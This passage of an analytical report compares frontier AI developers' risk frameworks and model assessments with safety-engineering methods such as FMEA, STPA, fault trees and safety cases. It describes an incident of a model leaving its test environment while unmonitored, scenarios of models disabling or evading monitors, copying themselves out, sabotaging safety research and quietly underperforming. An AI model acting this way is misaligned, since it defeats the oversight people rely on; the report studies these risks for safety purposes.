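The analyst would then ask why a sensible team might do so. The team might have judged the new model by the weaknesses of the previous one. It might also want to save computing power, since the monitoring that OpenAI has since made compulsory for its most capable training runs uses about 20% more, Constantin reports. That could tempt a team to leave monitoring off when a model seems harmless. The resulting requirement is that the software should not start a test until the monitor has responded.

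FMEA might have been less helpful because its priority score depends on how likely the team thinks a failure is. Suppose a team had added a row for "model leaves its test environment", with a severity of 9 and a detection score of 9. A team that underestimated the model would have scored the occurrence as 1, giving a priority of 81, which is lower than the 108 for the faulty filter in the fictional chat service. With an occurrence of 6, the priority would have been 486. In an STPA, the unsafe command would have stayed on the list whatever the team thought of the model's abilities.

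All this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI may also have had an internal analysis that included these questions, and a busy team may have ignored it. But asking them would not have taken much foresight, because the 2025 framework already mentions that a model might get past sandboxes and monitoring.

OpenAI has since answered some of these questions. Constantin reports that the new monitoring checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This target addresses the third question, although an analyst using STPA would also ask what a fast model can do in that time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections in order, beginning with the containment of models during research.

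### Can a company analyse a risk that has not yet emerged?

The developers justify this approach by arguing that traditional methods of risk analysis are hard to apply to risks that have not yet emerged. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up to share safety practices, made this argument in a June 2025 report. A car maker can count how often its brakes have failed, but AI developers have no comparable record of pandemics started with help from a chatbot.

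In its framework, Anthropic writes that it is too early in AI's development to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It admits that a drawback of this flexibility is that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. OpenAI writes in its own framework that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may need safeguards before any harm has occurred.

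The argument is a strong objection to using numbers. Anyone who put a probability on an engineered pandemic would be guessing, and multiplying several guesses in a fault tree would make the result look more reliable than it is. Yet some of the companies evidently think rough numbers are better than none. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm in three of its four legal risk categories, and NVIDIA gives risks numerical scores.

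The argument is much weaker against methods that need no numbers, such as STPA. An analyst needs to know who can give which commands and what information they receive, which a company can find out about its own staff and software today. OpenAI also did a preliminary hazard analysis of Codex in 2022, despite a lack of experience with such models.

The behaviour of a future model is very hard to predict, but the filters, monitors, sandboxes and approval procedures around it already exist, so developers can check them for existing faults, such as a monitor that nobody has switched on.

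When the Forum published its report in June 2025, it was fair to call a break-in by an AI model during a test hypothetical. After the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a real incident to study, with a known sequence of events. Safety engineers normally use such incidents to improve a risk analysis, and each incident makes the lack of data a less convincing reason not to do an analysis.

A company can describe how it identifies risks even if it is uncertain about them. For example, if experts met for two days, listed 40 ways a model could cause a catastrophe and voted for the worst five, the company could say so. The method would be crude, but outsiders could judge it and might notice what the experts had left out.

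### What the frameworks document

The table rates the evidence for each of the five techniques on the four-level scale. Merely naming a technique would count as level 1.

| Framework | How a risk gets in | Closest match to a structured technique | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (2026) | Four listed thresholds; each Risk Report must give its criteria | Safety case; scenarios about competitors | None reached |
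| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | Five criteria | Left half of a bow tie | None reached |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Unnamed "structured processes" | Risk scenarios, without a list or a method | None reached |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Foreseeable paths to severe harm | Backward reasoning, as in a fault tree | Mylius found no systematic method for identifying hazards in 2025 |
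| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Two broad categories with test limits | Numerical limits on test results | Not assessed |

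## Meta's threat scenarios and NVIDIA's risk scores

Meta and NVIDIA have published more than the companies discussed above about how they rate possible harms. Meta works backwards from catastrophes to tests, much as in fault tree analysis. NVIDIA multiplies three factors to score each hazard, as in FMEA. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta scored highest of five companies, at only 36%.

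### How Meta gets from a catastrophe to a test

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took its current form in April 2026, starts from eight outcomes the company wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta gives one or two "threat scenarios", brief accounts of how a model could help bring it about.

| Outcome | What happens | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Highly damaging attacks on computer networks become much easier or cheaper | 1 |
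| Cyber 2 | AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software | 1 |
| Cyber 3 | Criminals run fraud and scams on a huge scale | 1 |
| Chemical and biological 1 | People with low or moderate skill get known weapons of medium impact | 2 |
| Chemical and biological 2 | Skilled people get weapons of high impact | 2 |
| Chemical and biological 3 | Skilled people develop new biological weapons | 1 |
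| Loss of control 1 | Nobody can judge a model's safety before release | 2 |
| Loss of control 2 | Nobody can monitor what a model does in use | 2 |

Meta identifies outcomes and threat scenarios in workshops with its own experts and, where relevant, outsiders. Each outcome must meet four criteria: it must be devastating; it must be immediate or impossible to repair; it must be something nobody can cause in the same way today without general-purpose AI; and staff must be able to describe a path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. Staff then work out which abilities a model would need in each scenario and design tests for them.

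Meta first rates the model without its safeguards. It rates the model "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any one scenario. The rating is "critical" if continued development alone could do so, or if release would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not prevent this in the planned product. Any other model is "moderate or lower". Meta defines a substantial contribution as a material factor in the outcome, and unique enabling as an "essential controlling factor".

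If a gang that already breaks into hospital networks used a model to do so in a tenth of the time, the model would be a material factor, but the gang could still break in without it. In the 2025 predecessor, the Frontier AI Framework, Meta mainly asked whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario, so this model might have avoided the top rating.

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version more rigorous. That is fair for the test of whether a model is dangerous, but the consequences for a model found dangerous are milder. Under the old rules, Meta would stop work on a critical-risk model and would not release a high-risk one. Now it can proceed in both cases once it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

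### From a network attack to a risk rating

In the threat scenario for Cyber 1, for example, a model helps someone break into an organisation with typical security for far less money or time than they would need without advanced AI. The attacker might hold the organisation's data to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets. The model would need abilities such as running a whole break-in unnoticed and writing malware that common security software misses.

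Meta's testers begin with simple hacking puzzles that involve a single target. They score the model by pass@10, the chance that it solves a puzzle at least once in ten tries. If the model scores below 75% in every category of puzzle, its cyber risk is "moderate or lower" and testing can stop. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and tests the model on realistic networks with several machines and standard defences. For example, a single complete break-in within ten tries that sets off no alarm would confirm the "high" rating.

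Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the results for a model released in July. The model scored 97.0% on Cybench, so it went on to the harder tests, which included ten simulated attacks on networks, with 20 attempts at each. It gained an initial foothold in six, penetrated further in four, and completed one, in a single attempt out of 20. The first Muse Spark model had gained a foothold in three and gone no further.

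One success in 20 attempts has an even chance of meeting Meta's example, because ten attempts picked at random from the 20 would include the successful one half the time. Meta also doesn't say in its account whether the attack set off an alarm. Meta could not rule out that the model was high risk, so it treated the model that way as a precaution. It also considered that outside developers could connect the model to their own tools.

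Meta then added safeguards and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". In one test of the protected model, an automated attacker repeatedly reworded 254 requests for help with serious cyberattacks and succeeded with 3.9% of them. That rate is lower than for most of the rival models Meta tested, but Meta doesn't say how low it has to be. A fault tree would use an AND gate to combine the two findings, that the model can carry out the attack and that the safeguards fail to stop it. The analyst would then have to consider whether an attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it for every step of a break-in.

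### Is this scenario analysis or a fault tree?

Meta's procedure resembles scenario analysis less than the word "scenario" suggests. Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and looks for ways it could happen, whereas scenario analysis starts from possible futures and looks for risks in them. Meta's scenarios are a sentence or two long, and the three for cyberattacks mostly restate the outcome in more detail. None of them depends on, for example, whether a rival has released an equally capable model that anyone can download.

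The resemblance to a fault tree is stronger. Any one scenario is enough for a "high" rating, so the scenarios are in effect joined by an OR gate. But Meta has not published the detailed steps for each scenario, saying it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. This is a reasonable concern when the steps lead to a biological weapon, but it means that outsiders can't check the logic.

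The biological tests show why the gates matter. For Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company and a consultancy called Faculty wrote tests of "bottlenecks", the tasks that normally stop an attacker. Muse Spark earned at least half the available points on 8 of the 16 biological tasks, which Meta counts as "possibly enabling":

| Stage of an attack | Tasks at or above half marks |
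|---|---|
| Acquisition | 2 of 2 |
| Production | 4 of 11 |
| Delivery | 1 of 2 |
| Release | 1 of 1 |

If the 11 production tasks are successive steps in making one weapon, they belong under an AND gate, and the seven low scores suggest that the model can't help an attacker complete it. If they are alternative ways to make a weapon, they belong under an OR gate, and four routes may be open. The total of 8 out of 16 is the same either way. Meta rated the unprotected model "high" for chemical and biological risk, so it did not use the low scores to justify a lower rating. But with a diagram of the gates, which Meta may well have internally, its staff could also see which safeguard would block the most routes.

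Meta sets limits on test scores instead of giving probabilities for its scenarios. One example limit for a sufficiently capable model is harmful behaviour in at most 50% of runs on Agentic Misalignment, a test of how a model acts when its goals or survival are at stake. Meta measured 47.7% for the first Muse Spark, and the figure for version 1.1 was 1.1%. The framework contains no calculation that explains why the limit is 50%.

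Meta's framework also has no check that its list of scenarios is complete. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario. No method can guarantee that, but some make gaps easier to notice, such as the one in the part of the framework on loss of control.

Meta's approach to loss of control is otherwise one of the best ideas in the framework. Its researchers concluded that many possible disasters involve failures of the same few control mechanisms, so they start from those mechanisms instead of trying to list every disaster. This is similar to the thinking behind STPA. For "loss of ability to monitor AI behavior during operation", they give two scenarios, in which the model either disables or corrupts the monitor or changes its own behaviour to get past it.

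Another possibility is that nobody has switched the monitor on, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. An analyst who drew an OR gate under "nobody is monitoring the model" would probably ask what other causes belonged there. Meta's tests can't reveal this failure because they measure the model's abilities, and a model needs no special ability to go unmonitored. Meta lists a model escaping during a test only among the threats that need more research.

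Meta has published completed assessments as well as its method. The reports on Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 give the outcomes, test results and final ratings, and Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers another version in much the same way. These are not the latest models. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported a newer one in September. Meta has not published a completed threat model with every step from the attacker's first move to the catastrophe. Its threat modelling therefore reaches level 2 on the four-level scale, although the tests that follow from it are much better documented.

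Irregular, an outside security firm, has checked some of those tests. Its *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results consistent with Meta's cyber rating of the first Muse Spark. Irregular also developed the simulated network attacks that Meta used. Its work supports the conclusion about what the model could do, but does not assess whether Meta chose the right scenarios.

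### NVIDIA's score and FMEA

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA rates its AI products. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models when it published the document, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the document as one of 12 such policies.

NVIDIA starts with a "preliminary risk assessment", which rates the whole product from 1 to 5 on its use, its abilities and how independently it acts. The highest of the three ratings becomes the product's risk category. The assessment is not the same as a preliminary hazard analysis. Object-recognition software gets a low rating if a shop uses it to count stock and a higher one if a hospital uses it to track surgical instruments. A frontier model gets a 5, so an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, has to approve a detailed assessment.

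In the detailed assessment, engineers identify the product's hazards and score each one:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
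| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The score is the product of three parts and runs from 1 to 64. Simkin and colleagues call the parts likelihood, severity and observability, names that resemble FMEA's occurrence, severity and detection. Likelihood matches occurrence. Observability is close to detection, but NVIDIA also includes predictability in it.

NVIDIA's formula resembles FMEA but defines severity differently. FMEA bases severity on how bad the effect is, while NVIDIA bases it on how long the hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, so the number of people harmed does not affect the score.

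This can rank a less harmful problem above a more harmful one. In the fictional chat service, an offline misuse filter and a filter that blocks harmless chemistry homework tied at 108 under FMEA. If both problems are intermittent, instantaneous, hard to detect and random, each has a severity of 3 and an observability of 3. With a low probability, the offline filter scores 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. With a medium probability, blocked homework scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the engineers would address it before weapons misuse. NVIDIA's first step does consider what is at stake, but it rates the whole product, so it can't distinguish between two hazards in the same service.

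NVIDIA has thus kept the multiplied score that the car industry dropped, while taking the amount of harm out of severity.

### A sample score, worked through

The one sample row in NVIDIA's document covers disinformation that someone produces by giving the model a malicious prompt. Three controls reduce its risk score from 49 to 5. Blocking toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, limiting the number of requests slows the onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect.

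No combination of NVIDIA's factors gives 49. The nearest possible score is 48, so the number is probably just an illustration. Simkin and colleagues don't give the factors behind either score, but this is one way to get from 48 to 5 with those controls:

| | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 48 |
| After | 1 | 1 + 1 | 0.5 + 2 | 5 |

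If the controls affect nothing else, there is only one other way to reach the remaining score of 5, and it also requires the frequency to fall from 4 to 1. So blocking toxic prompts has to turn a highly probable hazard into a very improbable one. If it only reduced the frequency to 2, the remaining score would be 10. An engineer would need good test results to justify the 1, and the sample row has no column for them.

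The row also omits FMEA's most useful question, which is how a component such as the prompt filter could fail. It lists the model as the asset, the malicious prompt as the source, disinformation as the hazard and the filter only as a control. No other row covers the filter's failure either. NVIDIA has a collection of possible hazards, matched to the parts of its products, that might prompt engineers to add such a row, but the document doesn't include the collection.

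NVIDIA's formula encourages engineers to plan for what happens after something goes wrong. Because duration is part of the risk score, they can lower the score by preparing to withdraw a model or restore an earlier version, and by practising for emergencies. In a bow tie diagram, these measures would be recovery barriers.

### What NVIDIA took from car safety

NVIDIA also supplies technology for automated vehicles, and the document shares some terms with that work. One is the "V-model", which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Another is the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a product should work, such as motorways in daylight for an automated car.

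Simkin and colleagues mention automated vehicles as an example but don't name FMEA or ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars. They describe the third part of their risk score as "controllability", which in ISO 26262 refers to whether the driver or somebody else can avoid the harm. NVIDIA's factors cover only whether people can detect and predict the hazard, so a model openly copying itself to other computers could get a low score for detectability even if nobody could stop it.

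The operational design domain is a more useful borrowed concept. A frontier model is hard to assess partly because people can use it for almost anything. NVIDIA would allow a product's category to fall from 5 to 4 if engineers tested the model under well-defined conditions and then technically restricted it to those conditions. This would suit a model that only answers questions about a company's own software, but not a general chat service, which is meant to answer questions about anything.

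NVIDIA lists four hazards for frontier models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Simkin and colleagues say that NVIDIA identified these through its own risk analysis, but they don't publish that analysis or a score for any of the four. The document therefore contains a template but no completed analysis, which makes it level 2 evidence of a scoring method related to FMEA. Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA stores the relevant results in its model cards, the information sheets that accompany its models, so a completed analysis would most likely be there.

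## Published risk assessments of particular models

A company's safety framework describes what it intends to do, while its assessment of a particular model is evidence of what it did. Several published assessments contain reasoning that a safety engineer would recognise, even where the company doesn't name a technique.

### Google DeepMind's study of cyberattacks

The clearest example is *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages. Attackers study the target (reconnaissance), prepare malicious software (weaponization), get it to the target (delivery), use a flaw to run it (exploitation), secure lasting access (installation), control the compromised machines remotely (command and control), and steal,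 encrypt or destroy data (actions on objectives).

The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to know which stages of an attack AI makes easier. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past breaches, and chose seven common kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. For each kind they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. To find them, they drew partly on the breach records and partly on a study in which experts estimated how demanding each stage was relative to the others in historical cases.

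A made-up example shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose a gang needs 100 hours to carry out an attack and spends 60 of them finding a usable flaw. A model that halves the time for this stage saves 30 hours, while one that halves the time for all the other stages saves 20. If nobody in the gang can find a flaw, the first model may make the attack possible, but the second is useless to them.

Rodriguez and colleagues then picked 50 hacking puzzles that tested the bottleneck skills. The puzzles came from the private library of Pattern Labs, the security firm now called Irregular, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50:

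| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
| Writing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information about a target | 11.11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6.25% |

They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly made attacks faster and more numerous.

The percentages probably rest on very few puzzles. One success in nine gives 11.11%, and one in 16 gives 6.25%, so a single extra success could have doubled either figure. The model could also issue only 30 commands per puzzle, whereas a patient attacker would have continued. Rodriguez and colleagues list reconnaissance among the neglected stages where AI shows significant potential. An 11.11% success rate is weak evidence for that, but their records of real misuse support it better, since attackers were already using AI to research targets.

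The assessment's largest gap is that it does not translate puzzle results into attack costs. The method is supposed to end in a "cost differential score" showing how much a model lowers the cost of an attack. The results section gives success rates, and a heat map marks the stages where costs might fall, but neither estimates how many hours or dollars an attacker would save.

The attack chain still fits the definition of a structured technique because it has fixed stages and another analyst can see which ones the tests covered. The study therefore reaches level 3 on the four-level scale, though its technique comes from computer security and is not one of the five. The study's scores are long out of date. About a year and a half later, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the company's highest threshold for cyber capability.

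### One attack redrawn as a fault tree

Redrawing the chain as a fault tree shows what else an analyst would need. The example below is a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data and demand money to restore it. Each percentage is Gemini's success rate at the skill closest to that stage.

```
AI-assisted ransomware attack does serious damage
└─ AND
   ├─ Criminals pick a target and ask the model for help
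   │     PARTLY SUPPLIED: past attempts, but no yearly rate
   ├─ The model gives the help
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Safeguards are not running        LEFT OUT
   │     └─ Safeguards miss the request       LEFT OUT
   ├─ The criminals complete every stage
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Reconnaissance                    SUPPLIED: 11%
   │     ├─ Weaponization                     SUPPLIED: 30%
   │     ├─ Delivery                          NO SEPARATE RATE
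   │     ├─ Exploitation                      SUPPLIED: 6%
   │     ├─ Installation                      SUPPLIED: 40%
   │     ├─ Command and control               SUPPLIED: 40%
   │     └─ Actions on objectives             NO SEPARATE RATE
   └─ The victim can't stop or undo the attack in time
         LEFT OUT
```

A model working alone would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of completing every stage, if the four success rates are multiplied together. This counts the 40% once, because it measures the same skill at both stages. But criminals would do the stages they are good at themselves. For a gang that can do everything except write malware, the relevant figure is 30%. The same test results could therefore mean a negligible risk or a serious one, depending on the attacker. Touzet and colleagues make this criticism of capability tests in general, saying they often miss how attackers behave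 and whom they target.

The study says Google DeepMind develops safeguards such as misuse filters after this analysis, and it gives no failure rates for them. The tree can therefore describe the danger from an unprotected model but not from the product people use. It also has no figure for how much damage a successful attack would do.

The AND gate supports the advice to defenders. All seven stages must succeed, so blocking any one stops the attack, and it makes sense to look for the stage that is hardest for the attacker and cheapest to block. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes their costs, so the best stage to block may change.

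### OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats

A year before the Google DeepMind study, OpenAI had examined a similar question in biology with a controlled experiment, which tested whether GPT-4 helps people find out how to make a biological weapon. It published the results in January 2024 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. All participants did tasks covering five stages, from the initial idea to the release of a pathogen, and graders scored their answers out of 10.

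| Average gain from GPT-4 | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The study offers only weak reassurance, although many people found it reassuring. Each comparison involved only 25 people on each side, so if individual scores typically varied by two points around the average, GPT-4 would have had to add more than 1.1 points for the difference to be significant. OpenAI itself thought the model might help experts a little. The study also measured only whether people could find information, which is much easier than growing a pathogen.

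The five stages resemble the attack chain, and average scores hide how much a modest gain at every stage could matter. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each stage. The chance of completing all five is then about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises to about 8%, or two and a half times as much. However, OpenAI's scores out of 10 can't be converted into such chances, so the study is an experiment that could supply numbers for a risk model rather than a risk model itself.

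Better models soon made the original question less useful. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. It introduced stricter safeguards, which it called a precaution. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, records that this model had probably crossed the threshold for helping such people. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible", and its argument for that rating had to rest largely on the safeguards.

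The summary lists four groups of safeguards:

- classifiers, programs that check conversations for weapons content in real time
- controls on who can be exempt from those checks
- rewards for people who report weaknesses, along with research on attackers
- security against theft of the model

In a bow-tie diagram, these would be barriers on the left side, between a would-be attacker and the model's help. Anthropic (2026) reported real attempts at misuse, listing biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

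A developer can list a barrier in a risk assessment and still fail to keep it working. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons filters had not covered contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months. Contractors are probably less likely than members of the public to want a weapon, so the added danger may have been small. But the failure is almost identical to the one in the fictional misuse filter example, and testing the model's knowledge of biology would not have revealed it. An FMEA of the safeguards would have listed "filter does not run on some traffic" as a failure mode. If nobody noticed the gap for most of the eleven months, that failure mode would have deserved a detection score close to 10.

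### Anthropic's pathways to harm

Anthropic's risk reports are the most elaborate published assessments of a frontier company's own models. The first, a 2025 pilot, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harm that the model might cause on its own initiative. Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that his team at Anthropic spent six months on the report and gathered information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report covered nine pathways to catastrophe.

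In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) first presented general evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour. It then went through the pathways one at a time and stated how much reassurance each kind of evidence gave, much as an analyst fills in a hazard table. The general evidence was reassuring about plans that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without being detected, but less so about harm from a single action.

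The newest report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. It covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The first part has eight pathways, which the table groups by the argument that most directly applies to them:

| Pathways | Why Anthropic thinks catastrophe is unlikely |
|---|---|
| A model quietly makes less effort on safety research | This is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and staff may notice |
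| A model sabotages particular safety projects, plants flaws in code, or corrupts the training data of later models | It would probably need many attempts, and monitoring would catch at least one |
| A model copies itself out of Anthropic, or keeps running inside the company without permission | Anthropic would probably stop it before it did serious harm |
| A model undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments | Outside organisations use the models less than Anthropic does, and more cautiously |

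The argument about repeated attempts has four steps: the model tries many times, many of the attempts happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring detects at least one, and staff then prevent the harm. An engineer could draw this as an event tree with a branch for the failure of each step. If the monitoring catches one attempt in ten, it has about an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts, but only a 10% chance of catching a model that needs to act just once. The pilot's distinction between these two cases matters for this reason.

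Anthropic also set out how the arguments combine. For the eight pathways, it divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that affects a model's behaviour generally, and an unknown kind that appears only in certain situations. The risk from each kind is roughly a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do unchecked × chance that nobody checks it

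Anthropic adds up the three results, then adds the risk from pathways it has not listed and from deliberately created misalignment. The gates of a fault tree combine causes in much the same way, but most of Anthropic's factors are verbal ratings, such as "low" or "somewhat low", each with a written argument.

A fault tree analyst would look for a cause that several factors share, and here it is the possibility that Anthropic's first claim is wrong. That claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. If it is wrong, a clean test result is weaker evidence that a model is well behaved, and monitoring is less likely to catch a model that isn't.

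An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. If the chance of serious hidden misalignment is 1% and the chance that nobody would stop it is 30%, the chance of both is 0.3%. If there is also a 5% chance that the first claim is false, and in that case the two figures are 10% and 90%, the total rises to about 0.7%, and most of it comes from that unlikely case. Anthropic lists stronger covert abilities among the limitations of its argument. A diagram would show how many of the other claims depend on this one.

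The August report moves away from the pilot's form. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview gave about two pages to one pathway, in which a model copies itself and operates independently. The August report covers all eight pathways in about two pages, because most of the reasoning has moved into the numbered claims. The claim that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely takes up about 12 pages, and the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient takes up about two. The support for the second claim is essentially that staff thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight pathways.

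Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also included Claude's review of the assessment, an interesting experiment but a poor check on a report about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

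The August report publicly works through its argument, so readers can criticize its reasoning in the way a level 3 document allows. But it is a safety case rather than an example of any of the five techniques.

### OpenAI's "aspirational north star"

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

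According to 卜's Chinese-language news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's training safety guidelines require a document covering how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The senior leaders who review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

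The automatic stop is the kind of requirement an STPA produces, because it deals with feedback that arrives but has no effect. An analyst would also ask about feedback that never arrives. If the monitor isn't running, it raises no alerts that could go unacknowledged, so training would continue. A second rule is needed to stop training whenever the monitor stops working. OpenAI may well have such a rule, but the article doesn't mention one, or any set method, such as FMEA or STPA, for finding failures of this kind.

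### Why a safety case needs a risk model

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case has four parts: an objective, which is the level of safety the system must reach; an argument for why the system reaches it; evidence for that argument; and a scope, which states the conditions under which all this holds. They add that readers of a safety case should assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Koessler and Schuett, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the 2023 review of risk assessment techniques.

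In the paper's illustrative example, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody could show by experience alone that a system meets this standard, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event. A developer would instead have to build a risk model by breaking the catastrophe into steps, finding evidence about each one and combining the results.

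Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace risk modelling because it doesn't aim to map all the routes from hazard to harm, or to estimate how likely and severe each one is. They say the risk model should come first and supply material for the safety case.

For example, the developer of the fictional chat service might argue that the service is safe because the misuse filter catches 95% of weapon requests, citing a careful red team report. Every statement in the argument could be true, yet the service would be unsafe on the evening when the faulty update stopped the filter. Checking the argument more closely would not help much, because it omits this failure. An FMEA or an STPA would probably have found the failure, and the developer would then have had to add a claim that the filter runs whenever the service does.

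Buhl and colleagues largely agree. The evidence in their example includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, covering its method, a classification of the risks and an outside check. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether companies will identify risks properly if they are asked only for a safety case. Anthropic's two pages on the sufficiency of its threat modelling suggest that this worry is reasonable.

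A hazard analysis, such as an FMEA with 200 rows, lists what could go wrong, but it doesn't explain why the remaining risk is acceptable or whether the tests behind the ratings were good enough. A safety case provides that argument, which a board of directors needs when deciding on a release. A safety case must also justify the company's own rules. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer has to explain why models below a capability threshold in its safety framework are safe, as well as show that its model is below that threshold.

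Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics said that fixed design rules gave companies too little reason to examine their systems as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on this tradition to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but treats the method itself as an open research question.

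Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners elsewhere mostly consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence that they are. Critics, including Leveson, who developed STPA, have warned that safety cases can create false assurance. This is partly because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, whereas a hazard analyst looks for ways in which it isn't. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible response to this problem, and it would work better if the dissenter started from a list of the system's controls and asked how each one could fail.

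## What laws and codes require of a risk analysis

None of the main legal rules for frontier AI requires a company to write such a list or to use FMEA, a fault tree, STPA or a bow tie. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. Under it, companies identify risks through a structured process, write scenarios and model how each risk could come about. California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish a framework covering ten topics, which don't include the method of risk analysis.

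### Scenarios and risk modelling in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms specific to the most advanced capabilities. Developers can meet this duty by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that this part would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

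A company that signs the Code must first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which risks are systemic. The Code suggests 37 possible sources, including weak infrastructure security and a model's ability to evade oversight. The company's list of risks must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

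The company next writes "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and uses them for risk modelling. The Code defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways through which a systemic risk" from a model "might materialise". The drafters note that people often call it threat modelling, a term they avoided because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

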